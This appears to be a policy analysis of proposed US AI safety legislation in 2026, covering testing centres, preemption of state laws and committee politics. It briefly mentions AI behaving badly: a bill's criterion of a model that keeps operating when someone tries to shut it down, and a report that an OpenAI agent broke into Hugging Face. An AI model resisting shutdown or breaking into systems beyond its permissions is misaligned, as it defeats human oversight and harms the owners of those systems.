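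The FRONTIER Act does more to answer the objection. It would give the Commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by 18 November, up from five in July. The SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act would reportedly let the government block models in less urgent cases too.

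None of these would satisfy Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Sen. Bernie Sanders in September. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, some existing models might already qualify, since OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July. Until the sponsors say how many criteria a model must meet, no one can tell what the bill would ban.

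### Approval before release would help China

Cruz said in 2024 that China was "happy to sit back" while Congress handicapped American AI companies. He wanted legislation to be "incremental and targeted", according to Nextgov. Cantwell replied that the United States leads in innovation mainly because its government works with the private sector to set standards. Her argument supports voluntary standards but not compulsory approval, which S. 4178 didn't propose.

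Sponsors of stronger bills now use some of Cruz's language. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act "targeted", and Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wants "targeted" solutions from a new House caucus on AI safety. The word doesn't specify how long a company would have to wait or what would happen if officials missed a deadline.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act deals with delay better, because a developer could release its model if the NSA missed the 60-day limit. Supporters of the MONITOR Act's approval rule need to explain what would prevent an application from being held up for months.

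The harm from waiting also depends on what the law delays. A review before public release would delay sales, but a developer could usually continue its research and use the model internally, so two months without sales wouldn't necessarily put American researchers two months behind Chinese ones. A wait before a new model can help build its successor, which Amodei has raised as a possibility, would slow research more directly. Supporters of that idea would need to show that the extra safety justified losing some of America's lead, or get China to accept a similar limit.

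H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 would avoid this problem because neither bill requires approval. The comparisons with foreign AI under H.R. 9363 could also provide better evidence of how large the US lead is.

### A new office would duplicate existing ones

Supporters of the Center have often used this argument against creating other offices. Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who cosponsored S. 4178, told NOTUS in 2024 that the government couldn't afford to have every agency hiring its own AI experts. If the experts were "nested in NIST", he said, other agencies could use their knowledge. Obernolte made a similar argument at the January 2026 hearing.

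H.R. 9363 fits this argument well because it would codify an existing office, but it wouldn't stop the NSA or the Energy Department from building a separate testing program. S. 3952 would at least have NIST and the Energy Department share a testing program.

The FRONTIER Act fits less well because it would create a second office in the Commerce Department, though Obernolte could reply that testing models and regulating companies are different jobs.

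Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk. The agency would need many of the same specialists as the Center, and the two would have to compete for them unless his proposal moved the Center into the agency.

### How state laws got in the way

Preemption of state AI laws was already contentious before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. Technology companies and the White House's AI adviser had wanted the annual defense bill to override those laws, but in December 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

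The Great American AI Act draft combined the Center's statute with preemption of state laws. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people used or deployed them. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override. The document also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

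The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) instead says that the draft wouldn't override the Illinois law. Roll Call's account is more reliable because it cites the sponsor's explanation, and it also points out that the bill doesn't distinguish between "federalizing" a law and preempting it. Using the softer word "federalizing" makes little difference if a state can no longer enforce its own safety rules.

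Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government that companies build models in one state and people use them in all 50, so protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough". They have a point about catastrophic risks, since a cyberattack can cross state lines. But a national minimum would also protect everyone, while letting California set stricter rules.

Members of both parties opposed the draft. On the day of its release, the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, Reps. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, refused to support it. Their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) says the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The statement doesn't mention preemption, so the co-chairs may have had other objections. Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption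 a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported.

The Center itself wasn't the main obstacle. Two weeks after signing the commission's statement, Foushee helped introduce H.R. 9363, which would codify the Center without the draft's three-year ban on state laws. Lieu had already included a similar center in his own bill. On 18 June, a group of organizations told congressional leaders that the draft's efforts on federal standards were worthwhile, but that Congress could pursue them "on their own merits" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

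H.R. 9363 then passed its committee unanimously. Its confidentiality clause could still restrict what state regulators do with a company's information, but this is a much narrower limit than preemption. The bill could lose some of this support if House leaders combine it with others that override state laws.

In the week Trahan released the draft, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put pressure on her at home by running advertisements against a ban on state AI laws. Her planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

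Trahan's change should make a bill easier for Democrats to support, but it gives developers less of the "one national standard" that she and Obernolte promised, since a company could still face federal rules and stricter ones in New York. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change, and AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still hadn't settled the question.

### Which committees would write the law

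Each chamber refers bills to committees by subject, so sponsors can influence which committee handles a bill by choosing what the bill does. Committees also tend to favor agencies they already oversee. The House Science Committee oversees NIST and most federal research, but it has little control over business regulation. H.R. 9363 suits that committee well because the bill would strengthen a NIST office without regulating anyone.

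The FRONTIER Act would regulate companies, so the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee as well as the Science Committee. Energy and Commerce handles much of Congress's work on business and consumer protection, which makes a regulator in the Commerce Department a natural choice. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, and Obernolte sits on both committees.

A bill centered on CISA would normally interest the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, told MeriTalk that cyber defenders need advanced AI tools to find and fix vulnerabilities before adversaries exploit them. He wants Congress to give American innovators "room to lead". His priorities suggest he would support more help for CISA, but not necessarily a power to shut models down.

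S. 3952 has been waiting in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he was considering a markup of AI bills on 29 July but would probably want the administration's approval first. Cruz opposed the 2024 version of the bill, which may help explain the delay, since a committee chair decides which bills reach a vote.

That should change in January. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) predicts that Cantwell will take over the Senate Commerce Committee, though no chairmanship is official before 3 January. In the House, Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California is in line to chair the Science Committee. She lists AI, quantum technology and fusion as her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. She also wants laws that are "more prescriptive" about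 how agencies spend money, which could make it harder for Commerce to neglect the Center. But she thinks political disagreements may make AI legislation trickier than quantum or fusion bills.

Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who could chair the Intelligence Committee, may also favor NIST. His framework includes a bill called the SAFE AI Act, which shares its name with the separate bill by Jacobs and her colleagues. According to Crowell & Moring, Warner's bill would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models and would ban software meant to bypass their safety controls. His choice of NIST is encouraging for the Center because an Intelligence Committee chairman might be expected to favor the NSA.

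Some Democrats want a new committee to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee, a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against creating one to protect their own authority, according to Semafor reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with members from both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

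The new panel's effect would depend largely on whether it could send bills to the floor. The House select committee on China can investigate and recommend laws, but other committees have to write them. A similar AI panel could publicize the Center's problems while leaving the Science Committee in charge of the Center's statute. Congress gave more power to its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which wrote nuclear legislation from 1946 until the 1970s. A committee like that could look at Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security together, making it easier to settle their overlapping roles. But it would take months to set up, and its members might become too protective of the industry they oversaw, as critics said of the atomic energy committee.

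### The last weeks of this Congress and the start of the next

Congress is in its lame-duck session, between the election and the arrival of the newly elected members. H.R. 9363 will lapse on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first. Republicans will also lose control of the floor schedule that day, so Obernolte has more reason than Democrats to compromise now.

The annual defense bill could include the Center's statute, as supporters hoped it would in 2024. But the main push to add AI provisions to this year's bill is for restrictions on chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues reported that Johnson and Jeffries both support adding such restrictions. Their agreement might help the defense bill pass, but that would help the Center only if someone also added its statute.

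Voters gave the next Congress a reason to act. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. MeriTalk reported that the figure was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans. But the question combined AI with data centers, and many voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about testing frontier models.

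Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to a 19 November report by Smalley (2026), *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. After a serious AI incident, the caucus would bring in developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers. It also wants to help members who don't sit on the relevant committees contribute to legislation.

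A caucus can't hold an official markup or issue subpoenas, but this one might help sponsors combine their proposals. Its co-chairs support different approaches: Rep. Don Beyer is working on the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Nathaniel Moran cosponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, and Whitesides amended H.R. 9363.

Congress will also have plenty of other technology business. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' plans for investigations. Its entries from late November concern Nvidia, Google's dealings with schools, and companies that sell technology to Homeland Security, any of which could easily get more attention than the Center.

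President Trump is the biggest obstacle to a strong bill. Around the time of the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and that "only foolish leadership" would refuse its riches, according to MeriTalk. He has also encouraged the industry to police itself. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

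Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A testing body isn't central to any of these goals, so Democrats might have to add one to a deal mostly about other things. H.R. 9363 would be the easiest bill to add, because it imposes no duties on developers and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has already called the Center very important.
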